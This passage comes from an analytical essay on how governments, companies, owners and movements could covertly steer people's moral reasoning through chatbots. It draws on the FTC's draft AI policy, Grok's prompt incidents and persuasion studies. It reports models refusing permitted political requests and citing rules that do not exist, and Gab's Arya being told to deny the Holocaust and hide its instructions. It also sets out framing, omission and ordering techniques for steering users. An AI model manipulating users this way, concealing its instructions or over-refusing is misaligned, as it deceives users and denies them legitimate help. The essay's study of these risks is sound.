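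On the protective reading, this is ordinary consumer law. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the agency, agrees that AI products have no exemption from the ban on deception and points to recent cases against companies that misrepresented how well their AI worked. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, stresses that the legal theory covers what a company claims about its chatbot, not the chatbot's answers. A company could build a chatbot with a strong political slant so long as it did not claim or imply otherwise. Moriarty adds that the theory would also apply to a chatbot that secretly served advertisers. Such a rule would catch much capture, because it depends on intent and concealment.

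The argument that the draft is a means of pressure starts from the implied claims. As Moriarty also explains, the FTC treats ordinary marketing of an AI system as a promise that its output is free of ideology, so practically every developer has made the promise and somebody has to decide who has broken it. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a technology policy think tank, argues that the FTC cannot police claims of objectivity without policing objectivity itself. It notes that in 2004 the agency declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because the agency's chairman saw no way to assess the complaint without assessing the news. It also cites a 2024 Supreme Court decision that the government has no business correcting the balance of private speech.

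In a joint comment, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that a regulator has no purely factual version of a model to compare others with, because no developer can avoid value choices. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), EFF objected to the government becoming an arbiter of truth. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the FTC to withdraw its draft AI policy.

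Officials' behavior supports the worry about pressure. An opinion piece in The New Republic, hostile to the administration, reports that Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to four companies in July 2025 because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that an unflattering answer might be consumer fraud. The same piece notes that the FTC's draft mentions xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, only once, quoting its advertising as an example of how firms promise accuracy, although xAI has the best-documented record of hidden political instructions. The FTC also became less independent in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the president may remove its commissioners at will, as Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026) explains. The president can now dismiss commissioners because he dislikes their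 decisions about what counts as ideological.

The protective reading is strongest where a regulator can prove a broken promise without judging any moral view, for example when a company publishes one system prompt and runs another. It is weakest on moral questions. The draft gives the example of a developer that distorts factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". A regulator can check a date or a figure, but it would have to rely on its own moral view to find a distortion in an answer about what a country owes to the descendants of people it enslaved. Existing measures of neutrality also require someone to choose the standard. A narrower rule that required companies to run their models on the instructions they publish would protect users and leave much less room for abuse.

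The FTC had not finalised the statement when PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reviewed it after comments closed on 31 July. The agency had given no date for a final version and, PYMNTS noted, had no test for telling an honest mistake from deliberate steering. Later commentary, including DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, still called it a proposal. The FTC meanwhile opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), which connects the inquiry with a wave of security breaches by AI agents, not with ideology. A draft that is never finalised takes little effort from the agency and can still make companies cautious. The New Republic cites a warning from the Brennan Center, a legal institute,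 that companies facing a vague standard will over-comply. This is plausible for firms with government contracts to lose, but hard to confirm from outside.

### Speech restrictions that spread without an order

A government's rules may influence chatbots abroad even if it never contacts the companies that make them. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, an expert body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, published its first study of language models. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* describes how the Board put seven kinds of request to ten commercial models, including some from Meta. The requests were for material such as critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest, aimed at authorities in ten places. Five of these places tolerate such criticism, including Chile, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the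 other five punish it, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand.

NDTV's *Top AI Models Are Less Critical Of Repressive Regimes* reports that the models refused 34% of requests about places with restrictive laws and 14% of those about permissive places. The requests came from a user in Australia, where none of those restrictive laws apply. Some models justified a refusal by citing rules that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist.

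The study measured refusals to write political material, such as limericks, which does not show that the models change what people believe. The models were also more likely to tell users to support governments that permit free speech, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. A user who asked one of these models which government to support might therefore get an answer that censors would dislike, but the model might then refuse to help her act on it.

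The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* leaves open whether anyone intended the pattern. The models may have absorbed it from their training text, or the companies may have weighed the legal risks of offending certain governments. The same uncertainty applies to a May 2026 study in *Nature*, which found that American models answered differently in different languages. ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but was more equivocal in Chinese. LiFO's *Νέα μελέτη δείχνει ότι τα μεγάλα AI μοντέλα δυσκολεύονται* reports that the study's researchers found no evidence of governments deliberately shaping chatbot output, but saw every reason to think governments would try.

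Neither study therefore documents capture. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, still contrasts the Board's measurements with the speculative premise of the FTC's draft. The contrast is fair as a comparison of evidence, but the FTC was concerned with deliberate distortion, and the Board could not show that anyone had acted deliberately. The Board did find that restrictive governments benefit from the pattern without spending anything. Now that the pattern is public, a company that keeps it to protect its business in those countries would be making a deliberate choice.

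### Firms and their owners

Advertising is the most familiar motive for a firm to steer moral deliberation. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers and that ads would not appear near sensitive subjects such as politics and mental health. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would stay free of advertising. Most advertisers have no interest in users' ethics, but some sell products that raise moral questions. An airline, a meat producer or a betting company would gain if fewer people felt guilty about flying, eating meat or gambling. OpenAI's promise rules out letting such companies influence answers, and nobody seems to have shown that OpenAI has broken it. The motive still grows as advertisers provide a larger share of a firm's income.

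American law is best equipped to deal with steering for financial gain. Szóka and colleagues, who oppose the FTC's draft, accept that an AI system's advice on products may be deceptive if it conceals a financial interest. But they hold that the agency has no jurisdiction over speech without an economic motive. Oddly, the law could then reach an owner who takes money to play down the suffering of farm animals, but not one who does it from conviction. The FTC's draft calls motives irrelevant, and for users that is surely right, since their reasoning goes wrong in the same way in both cases.

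Firms also care what the public thinks about regulating them. In 2020 Uber used its app to urge people to vote for Proposition 22, a California measure that exempted its drivers from employee status. In 2024 TikTok showed its users a message asking them to call Congress about a bill that could ban it. Both companies did this openly, so neither case was capture, but both used their product to reach voters on a question that affected their survival. AI companies have similar interests. Leading the Future, a political fund with backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and favours light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stronger safeguards. This spending shows how much the companies value the outcome. It is not evidence that either side has adjusted a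 model's answers about AI policy, but when users ask a chatbot whether its maker needs regulating, the maker probably has a preferred answer.

Favour with governments can matter more to a firm than public opinion. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that its own now had a political lean comparable to that of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The New Republic treats this as surrender to political pressure. Meta presented it as removing a bias that came from training data, and some evidence supports the claim that the bias was real. In May 2025 researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth published ratings by more than 10,000 Americans, who saw nearly every major model as leaning left, and the Democrats among them agreed. Meta may have corrected a fault and pleased the administration with the same change. It disclosed the direction of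 the change, which counts in its favour, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have corrected a rightward lean as eagerly.

Governments can severely penalize companies that displease them. The New Republic reports that the administration cut Anthropic off from federal work after the company refused a Pentagon demand. A federal judge called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and the two sides later reached an agreement. The dispute was not about the moral views of Anthropic's models, but other developers could see from it that refusing a government demand might lose them federal work.

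### Grok and an owner's convictions

An owner may also believe that a chatbot is wrong and want to correct it. Musk has made this criticism of chatbots in general since 2023, when he complained that developers were training ChatGPT to be politically correct and announced plans for a truth-seeking rival. That rival became Grok, which xAI built into his social network X. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said an employee had made the change without approval.

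On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had promoted, when users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 am on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not name the person responsible. By xAI's own account, someone with access tried to steer users, but any claim that Musk wanted this is an inference from his opinions. The attempt was too clumsy to persuade many people, because Grok raised the subject in reply to unrelated questions.

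On 4 July Musk told users that xAI had improved Grok significantly. The published prompt soon instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to code outside the language model, which had brought back old instructions and was active for 16 hours. One instruction told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it copied extremist users. On this account, nobody intended Grok to praise Hitler. But xAI had at some point written instructions that pushed Grok in one political direction, and it could not predict their effects.

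Grok 4, which xAI launched the day after those posts, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered a controversial question. TechCrunch found the line "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration" in one of Grok 4's reasoning logs. xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinions and looked for those of the company or its owner. The company then changed the prompt. If the explanation is right, a chatbot that has learned who owns it can bring its owner's views into its answers without anyone ordering it to.

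The strongest evidence of deliberate steering comes from a New York Times report of September 2025. According to the report, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and a new version named low birth rates, one of his long-standing concerns. The newspaper also put standard political questions to successive versions of Grok. By mid-July the answers to more than half had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. Musk could evidently change one answer overnight but did not fully control Grok's answers as a whole. He announced the correction publicly, so this is not a plain case of capture. But most people who later asked Grok about the future of civilisation would not have seen his post, and he did not explain by what standard he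 was correcting the answer.

The penalties were light. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and xAI faced days of ridicule. Less than a week after the posts praising Hitler, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Grok's output embarrassed xAI again in November 2025, when it rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed manipulative prompts from users. He has also extended the project to Grokipedia, an encyclopedia generated by Grok that he offers as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. An owner with his convictions and wealth, who answers to few other shareholders, can treat such embarrassment as minor.

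### Movements

Religious, political and ethical movements exist to change what people value, so each person they persuade matters a great deal to them. They usually reach far fewer people than a large developer does, and most of those people sought them out. Magisterium AI, which the Catholic technology company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions from a library of Church documents and cites them, so a user who asks it about contraception knows roughly what to expect. Movements also police their own tools. In April 2024 the American group Catholic Answers released a chatbot presented as a priest, Father Justin. Within days it changed the character to a layman, after Catholics objected that the chatbot had claimed to be ordained and had offered absolution.

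Groups that try to offset a bias tend to be less open, because in claiming to correct others they also claim to be unbiased themselves. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, offers a chatbot named Arya. In April 2024 users extracted its hidden instructions, which described it as unbiased and impartial but also told it, among other things, to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, and never to reveal the instructions. Before then, users could guess at Gab's politics but could not have known about these instructions. Of all the tools that movements have built, Arya comes closest to capture, and it would be no better if its hidden instructions had been humane.

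A movement has more to gain from influencing a general chatbot than from building its own. Compassion in Machine Learning, a small group concerned with animals, produces training text intended to make language models give more weight to non-human suffering. It publishes its aims and controls no major model. If a developer quietly adopted such material because its staff shared the cause, users would become more sympathetic to animals through a chatbot they thought was neutral. Many philosophers think that view of animals is correct, but even people who agree might object if the meat industry quietly influenced a chatbot in the same way.

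Effective altruists and people worried about AI risk deserve the same scrutiny, since they supply much of the enthusiasm and some of the money for tools that aid reflection. The Future of Life Foundation, which grew out of the movement to reduce AI risk, ran a fellowship on AI for human reasoning in 2025. Forethought, which comes from the same intellectual circle, argues for such tools. People with ties to this circle also work at AI developers. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, previously worked at Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder in effective altruism. All of this is public, and none of it shows that anyone is steering moral deliberation. Hadshar's warnings about small groups that shape other people's "ideological commitments" suggest that at least some in this circle take the danger seriously, including when AI companies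 are in control.

Funders of these tools are tempted to judge them by the conclusions users reach. Many effective altruists believe that people who reflect carefully will come to care more about animals, distant strangers and future generations. A funder with that belief may conclude that a tool is faulty if its users become less concerned about the far future. If the funder then asks for changes it would not have requested had users become more concerned, it has begun to steer them, probably without thinking of it as steering. The Cosmos Institute, which funds AI for truth-seeking in the tradition of classical liberalism, faces a similar temptation when users come to favour more state control after reflection. Either funder could guard against this by committing in advance to standards for good reflection that do not mention conclusions, and by continuing to fund tools that meet those standards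 even when it dislikes the results.

### What holds controllers back

Being caught steering moral deliberation can be expensive for a listed company. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, because Google had tuned it to show a range of people and had not foreseen the cases where that made no sense. Google suspended the feature, and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. Its parent company lost about $90 billion in market value on one day that month. Press reports linked the fall to the affair, although share prices move for many reasons. If investors reacted that way to an unintended error, they might react more strongly to a secret plan. A private company with one dominant owner does not face this pressure from the stock market.

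Competition helps limit steering if users can detect it and switch to another AI. But it can reward firms for slanting their AI toward customers who want their opinions confirmed. Rival developers also have different ideas of fairness. The discussion paper *LLM Civic Discourse Convening* notes that OpenAI aims for a ChatGPT without political bias in any direction, while Google's Gemini has been far more reluctant to discuss political figures and elections. A user who compares the two may struggle to tell whether their answers differ because of policy or because a developer is trying to influence her.

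Staff can refuse to carry out an order, or tell the press about it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign after the board fired the chief executive, and the board gave in. A secret plan to change users' moral views would probably offend many of the same people, but staff are a weaker check when fewer of them have to know about the plan. Hadshar worries about a future in which AI systems loyal to a few people at the top replace the employees who might object. Employees can also interfere with a model themselves. xAI said that individual employees had changed Grok's prompt without anyone's approval.

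Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies regardless of the controller's politics. It would be hard to apply to a system that slightly shifted someone's view of euthanasia, because a court would need to find that the person's behaviour had changed and that the change had harmed somebody or was likely to.

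Many controllers also have good reasons to want an honest tool. A hospital that consults a model about consent needs advice that will stand up in court, and a ministry that misreads a public consultation may pass a law people refuse to obey. Companies that sell to both sides of politics lose customers if either side stops trusting them. Some of the people who build these systems would be ashamed to manipulate anyone. These motives probably explain why most moral advice from chatbots today is as even-handed as it is. But users cannot see these motives, and a new owner or government can replace the people who hold them.

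## How a controller can steer one person's moral reasoning

Suppose a country is about to vote on assisted dying. Ruth, who is undecided, asks her usual chatbot whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill people end their lives. The chatbot's controller wants the proposal to fail and can influence her at several points between her question and the answer, without showing her a false sentence.

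### Where a controller can act

The model always receives Ruth's question together with a system prompt, which the controller can use to frame the question as one about protecting vulnerable patients or about the freedom to choose. The controller can also rewrite the question itself. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that researchers found language models favour inaction in moral dilemmas and answer "no" more often than "yes". If Ruth's chatbot has the same tendency, it might answer "no" both to "Should the law allow this?" and to "Should the law keep forbidding this?", so whoever words the question could choose the result.

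The controller also influences which considerations the model raises. On assisted dying, relevant considerations include the relief of suffering, the right to decide about one's own life, the duties of doctors, mistaken prognoses, the quality of palliative care and the pressure that disabled people might feel. A short answer can cover perhaps four of these. If three of the four are objections, the answer as a whole can lean against a law permitting it even though every sentence is accurate and relevant.

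If the chatbot searches the web, the controller can decide where it looks and which sources it treats as reliable. The chatbot might then favor a campaign group's collection of troubling cases over a health ministry's annual figures, though both may be accurate. Ruth can follow the links and confirm that each source supports the sentence that cites it, but this won't show her which sources the chatbot left out.

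The order in which facts are presented can change the impression they leave. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read people a list of adjectives describing a stranger. Those who heard "intelligent" first and "envious" last formed a better opinion of him than those who heard the list in reverse. A model can also vary the emphasis, for instance by illustrating one side with a named patient and the other with a percentage, or by stating one side's points without qualification and introducing the other's with "some people argue".

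The chatbot could use information about Ruth to choose its arguments. If it has a record that her father is in a care home, it might dwell on old people who fear becoming a burden. Personalisation added little in the largest test so far, though it is probably the most feared method. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave some models information about the person they were trying to persuade, which increased the effect by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. No form of personalisation they tried added more than one point. However, their models had at most a short statement of the person's views and some demographic details, much less than a chatbot can learn in a year of conversations.

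Ruth is least likely to notice what the answer leaves out. She could ask for the best argument on the other side, but the controller's instructions apply to that reply too, so the model may give her a weak version.

A controller can automate these choices. Hackenburg and colleagues had models draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This made the open models they tested 2.3 points more persuasive. One small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. With this method, the controller chooses only the conclusion, and the software finds the framing, order and emphasis that lead people to it. An investigator might then find no instruction to omit or emphasise anything, so evidence of intent would have to come from the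 goal the controller set.

### One line in Grok's instructions

The social network X has an "Explain this post" feature that asks Grok to give readers context for another user's post. X publishes the feature's prompt, so outsiders can test what each line does. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, ran the prompt on 78 posts about abortion, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, each from a different account. Grok gave three one-sentence claims per post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170 claims. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.4, label each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

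When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers measured the difference in support as follows:

support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

A value of zero would mean Grok backed both sides equally often. The estimate was 0.24, with a 95% range from 0.09 to 0.38. Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts slightly more often than pro-life ones, by 0.04.

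The prompt contains four guidelines for a good response, and the researchers removed each in turn. One guideline for Grok is to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". ("Based" is internet slang, popular on the American right, for sticking to an opinion regardless of what others think.) This guideline alone added 0.20 to the support bias, and without it neither bias was statistically significant. The other three changed the mix of claims without significantly increasing either bias. For example, the guideline to provide relevant scientific studies led to fewer neutral claims.

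The guideline doesn't mention abortion and calls for truth and objectivity. A careful reader of the published prompt might have guessed at a political lean, but could hardly have predicted its size or that it would affect answers about abortion. Publishing the prompt therefore did little to help users knowingly accept its influence. The audit shows that the wording had an effect, but not that anyone at X wanted Grok to favour the pro-life side, so it does not demonstrate deliberate capture.

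The posts date from 2016 and concern one topic, and the researchers queried Grok through its API instead of pressing the button on X. The pro-life posts may also have been easier to support with facts. That could explain part of the overall gap, but not the change when the researchers removed a guideline and kept the same posts. They measured Grok's claims, not what readers came to believe, and separately modelled how such a slant might spread through a network of users.

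### Steering without a false statement

Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that requiring a model to be accurate would not prevent steering. The law may not cover steering that uses only true facts either. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that EU rules on harmful content would apply to a slant like Grok's, because content has to be false or misleading to count as misinformation or disinformation.

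The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that an adviser can steer even a perfectly rational listener who knows what the adviser is doing. In their example, a prosecutor chooses what to investigate, reports the results honestly and still gets a judge to convict more defendants than are guilty. The same calculation applies to an adviser on moral questions.

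Suppose that over the years Ruth brings her adviser 100 questions, each of which turns on a single claim, such as that a proposed law would endanger vulnerable patients. She acts on a claim, for instance by voting against the law, if she thinks it at least 50% likely to be true. She starts at 30% each time, and 30 of the 100 claims are in fact true. The adviser wants her to act as often as possible. It argues for all 30 true claims and for 3 in 7 of the 70 false ones, which is another 30. When Ruth hears it argue for a claim, she works out the probability that the claim is true:

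0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

That is just enough for her to act. When the adviser doesn't argue for a claim, she knows the claim is false and does nothing. She therefore acts 60 times, whereas with an honest adviser, which argued only for true claims, she would have acted 30 times. The adviser cannot get her to act more often, because if it argued for more of the false claims, its support would leave her less than 50% confident in the claim and she would ignore it.

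Ruth has made no error of reasoning, and her average confidence across the 100 claims is still 30%. The adviser need not have told her anything untrue, because most false claims have some real considerations in their favour. But she now acts on 30 false claims. Without an adviser, she would have acted on none of the claims and been wrong about the 30 true ones. She makes 30 mistakes either way, so the advice has not helped her, though it has been very useful to the controller.

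The result assumes that the adviser knows which claims are true, that Ruth knows how often it argues for false ones, and that it cannot depart from that rule once she has asked. It also assumes that she acts once her confidence reaches exactly 50%, that both kinds of mistake are equally bad for her, and that she has no other source of information. Software fits the fixed-rule assumption unusually well, because training and the system prompt largely determine how a model will respond before anyone asks a question.

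The assumption that Ruth knows the rule is much less realistic, and knowing it protects her. If she wrongly believed that the adviser argued only for true claims, it could argue for all 100 and she would act every time, making 70 mistakes. A controller therefore has good reason to keep the rule secret. The model also fits factual premises better than purely moral claims, because Ruth cannot check the adviser's record on moral claims and so cannot work out its rule.

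Now suppose Ruth can consult a second source that is right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the adviser's.

| Ruth's sources | Times she acts, out of 100 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 |
| Honest adviser | 30 | 0 |
| Steering adviser | 60 | 30 |
| Second source alone | 38 | 20 |
| Second source and steering adviser, same rule as before | 30 | 12 |
| Second source and steering adviser, rule adapted to the second source | 43 | 20 |

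If the adviser keeps its old rule, the second source removes all of its advantage. It can do better by sometimes making a more reliable case, one that persuades Ruth even when the second source disagrees. Even then, it gets her to act only about five more times than she would have with the second source alone. Without that source, it could raise the number from 0 to 60. Most of this protection depends on the second source being independent. If both sources follow the same rule on the same claims, Ruth learns nothing from the second one and acts 60 times again.

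### How far conversations move people

The calculation shows what a controller could do to an ideal reasoner, but real users may be easier or harder to move. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) came close to testing capture itself in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, because they hid the model's slant from participants. They had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, each talk with a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the model.

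Democrats who consulted the conservative version moved an average of 5.7% of the budget out of education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal version took 6.6% from public safety and gave 5% more to education. The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative version framed the budget in terms of citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal version framed it in terms of equity and vulnerable residents.

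The participants also discussed obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Four-fifths of their opening questions asked what the topic was, which left the framing to the model. The conservative version moved Democrats towards the conservative side on every kind of topic. The liberal version had no extra effect on topics that liberals tend to support, apparently because the neutral version had already moved both parties in that direction.

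About 54% of the people who talked with a slanted version noticed that it was biased, and their views shifted about as much as those of people who didn't notice. This suggests that warning users may not protect them. But the sample was small, and people who notice bias may differ from others in ways the researchers could not control for.

A model can move opinions without being told to persuade. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which several models were told only to discuss politics and include their own thoughts. People of all political leanings became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

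Models that try to persuade have larger effects. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes and then rated it again. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, compared with people who had no such conversation. Models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who began by disagreeing by 26.5. Telling models to recast an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values worked less well than just telling them to persuade.

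In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI models and people persuaded participants on ten British policy questions. Participants were not told which they were talking to. The models moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The debaters, four of whom were former world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

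The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can supply. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Models limited to human speed and message length made about 12, and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a model raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

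Elections are harder to influence, because most voters already know the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* reports larger effects on candidate preference than are usually observed from video advertisements. The participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the study tested open advocacy. Hidden steering might work better because people would be less on guard, or worse because a controller who wants to stay hidden cannot push as hard.

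Most of these studies measured political opinions, but the smaller number on moral judgement found similar effects. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice about everyday moral dilemmas. People rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, yet the models changed participants' judgements just as much. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar result from 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still moved towards the AI's advice.

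Distrust of AI is a weaker safeguard than it seems. People in the 12-country study changed their views most when the AI appealed to duties and rights, and they trusted advisers less when the advice was utilitarian, weighing total benefits and harms. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes the same distrust in earlier research. A controller whose real reasons are utilitarian might therefore have its model argue from duty instead.

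### Whether truth has an advantage

Defenders of moral advisers can reply that users judge the reasons for themselves. If good reasons are easier to find for true conclusions than for false ones, a controller who steers people towards a false conclusion is at a disadvantage, and users who think carefully will tend to reject that conclusion.

Some evidence suggests that there are limits to how well a model can persuade people with false claims or bad arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs, and took this as support for the view that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model told to make up information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. When Landes and colleagues had a model defend its moral advice with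 patently absurd reasons, the advice seemed to lose some of its influence.

The debate result is weaker than it looks, because a model's beliefs may be false. A controller who changed those beliefs through training might gain the same advantage for whatever conclusion it preferred. The findings are also preliminary, and the debates concerned subjective questions. Even if a lie is easier to refute than to tell convincingly, someone has to be present to refute it, and Ruth is alone with her adviser.

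Users are also poor at spotting inaccuracy. In the 2026 experiments, people's belief that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. People also felt they had learned just as much from conversations with many inaccurate claims as from more accurate ones.

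More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checkers and an automated checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But for one version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to persuade with facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Lin and colleagues' models made errors even though they were told to be truthful, and Nature Asia reports that the models supporting right-wing candidates made more errors in all three countries.

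The most troubling result for this reply comes from Landes and colleagues, who found that a model that gave good reasons for its moral advice persuaded people no more than one that gave none. Participants appear to have asked only whether each piece of advice seemed good enough. If most users do this, the quality of the reasons protects them only from plainly absurd advice.

Truth does seem to have an advantage over crude falsehood, but the evidence for any larger advantage is weak. The reply also does not account for omission, since Ruth can judge only the reasons she sees.

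A model can persuade people without steering them, however. Stray argues that people should sometimes change their minds, and that a model trained never to influence anyone would have to hide good arguments from them. A shift of 10 points may mean that users learned something important. Researchers could test for steering by showing users the considerations the model left out and then asking them again. If the users moved back, the omission had steered them; if not, the model's reasons probably justified the change.

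### From one conversation to years of use

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. A summary of Lin and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third remained after more than a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the people from their comparison with human experts, most of whom had taken part about ten months earlier. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

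Everyday use might have even smaller effects. The participants were paid volunteers who focused on a political conversation for 9 to 14 minutes, which few people do unprompted. They had no strong opinion on many of the issues. A moral conviction that someone shares with their family or congregation is probably harder to change than a view on housing policy, and if it does change, other people will help to restore it.

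But a controller can influence the same user over many conversations. Suppose each conversation leaves a shift of 1.9 points, as measured in the follow-up. If these shifts added up, ten conversations on the same question would produce a shift of 19 points. If each conversation only renewed the effect of the last, the shift would stay near the level of a single conversation for as long as the user kept coming back. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research. The participants also had no history with their adviser, whereas a regular user may have come to trust hers and check it less.

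A temporary effect can still change a decision made while it lasts. People who gave to Save the Children after talking with a model were no more generous than others when they had a new £1 to give four and a half months later, but the charity had already received the first donation. If Ruth asks her chatbot about assisted dying the day before the vote, the effect only has to last until she votes.

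Researchers could not easily settle the question by experiment, because secretly steering people's moral views for a year would be unethical. Fisher and colleagues limited the risk by choosing relatively neutral topics and telling participants afterwards what they had done. Companies change their models for millions of users every few months, and they could compare what those users say about moral questions before and after each change. Outsiders would have to rely on the companies to publish the results.

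## How a controller can steer a group's deliberation

When a panel of citizens discussing assisted dying lets an AI mediator draft the statements it chooses among, whoever controls the mediator can change the panel's conclusion without changing any member's mind. This is easier than persuading the members individually. Officials may then take the conclusion for the public's considered view, and the members may come to accept it themselves.

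### The Habermas Machine step by step

The Habermas Machine starts with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of a small group, usually five people, spends five minutes privately writing an opinion. The machine uses two fine-tuned models. The generator turns the opinions into a set of candidate statements, for example 32, and the reward model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank them. The machine then uses the predicted rankings in a simulated election, counted by the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats every other one wins. If none does, the method compares chains of pairwise victories to find a winner.

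In the 2024 experiments, members then ranked a set of the machine's statements themselves, and the same rule picked the winner. They wrote private criticisms of the winning statement, the machine drafted new statements in response, and members ranked those too. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised one. The whole round took about 15 minutes.

Members never speak to one another. This keeps confident talkers from dominating, but it also means that no member can compare the group's statement with what the others wrote. A dishonest controller could interfere at every step:

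| Step | What a controller could change | What members would see |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Its wording, or which questions reach the group | An ordinary question |
| Written opinions | What the generator receives, for instance by dropping or shortening some opinions | Their own opinion, as they typed it |
| Candidate statements | The range of positions in the drafts | A few finished statements |
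| Predicted rankings | The predictions for some members | Nothing |
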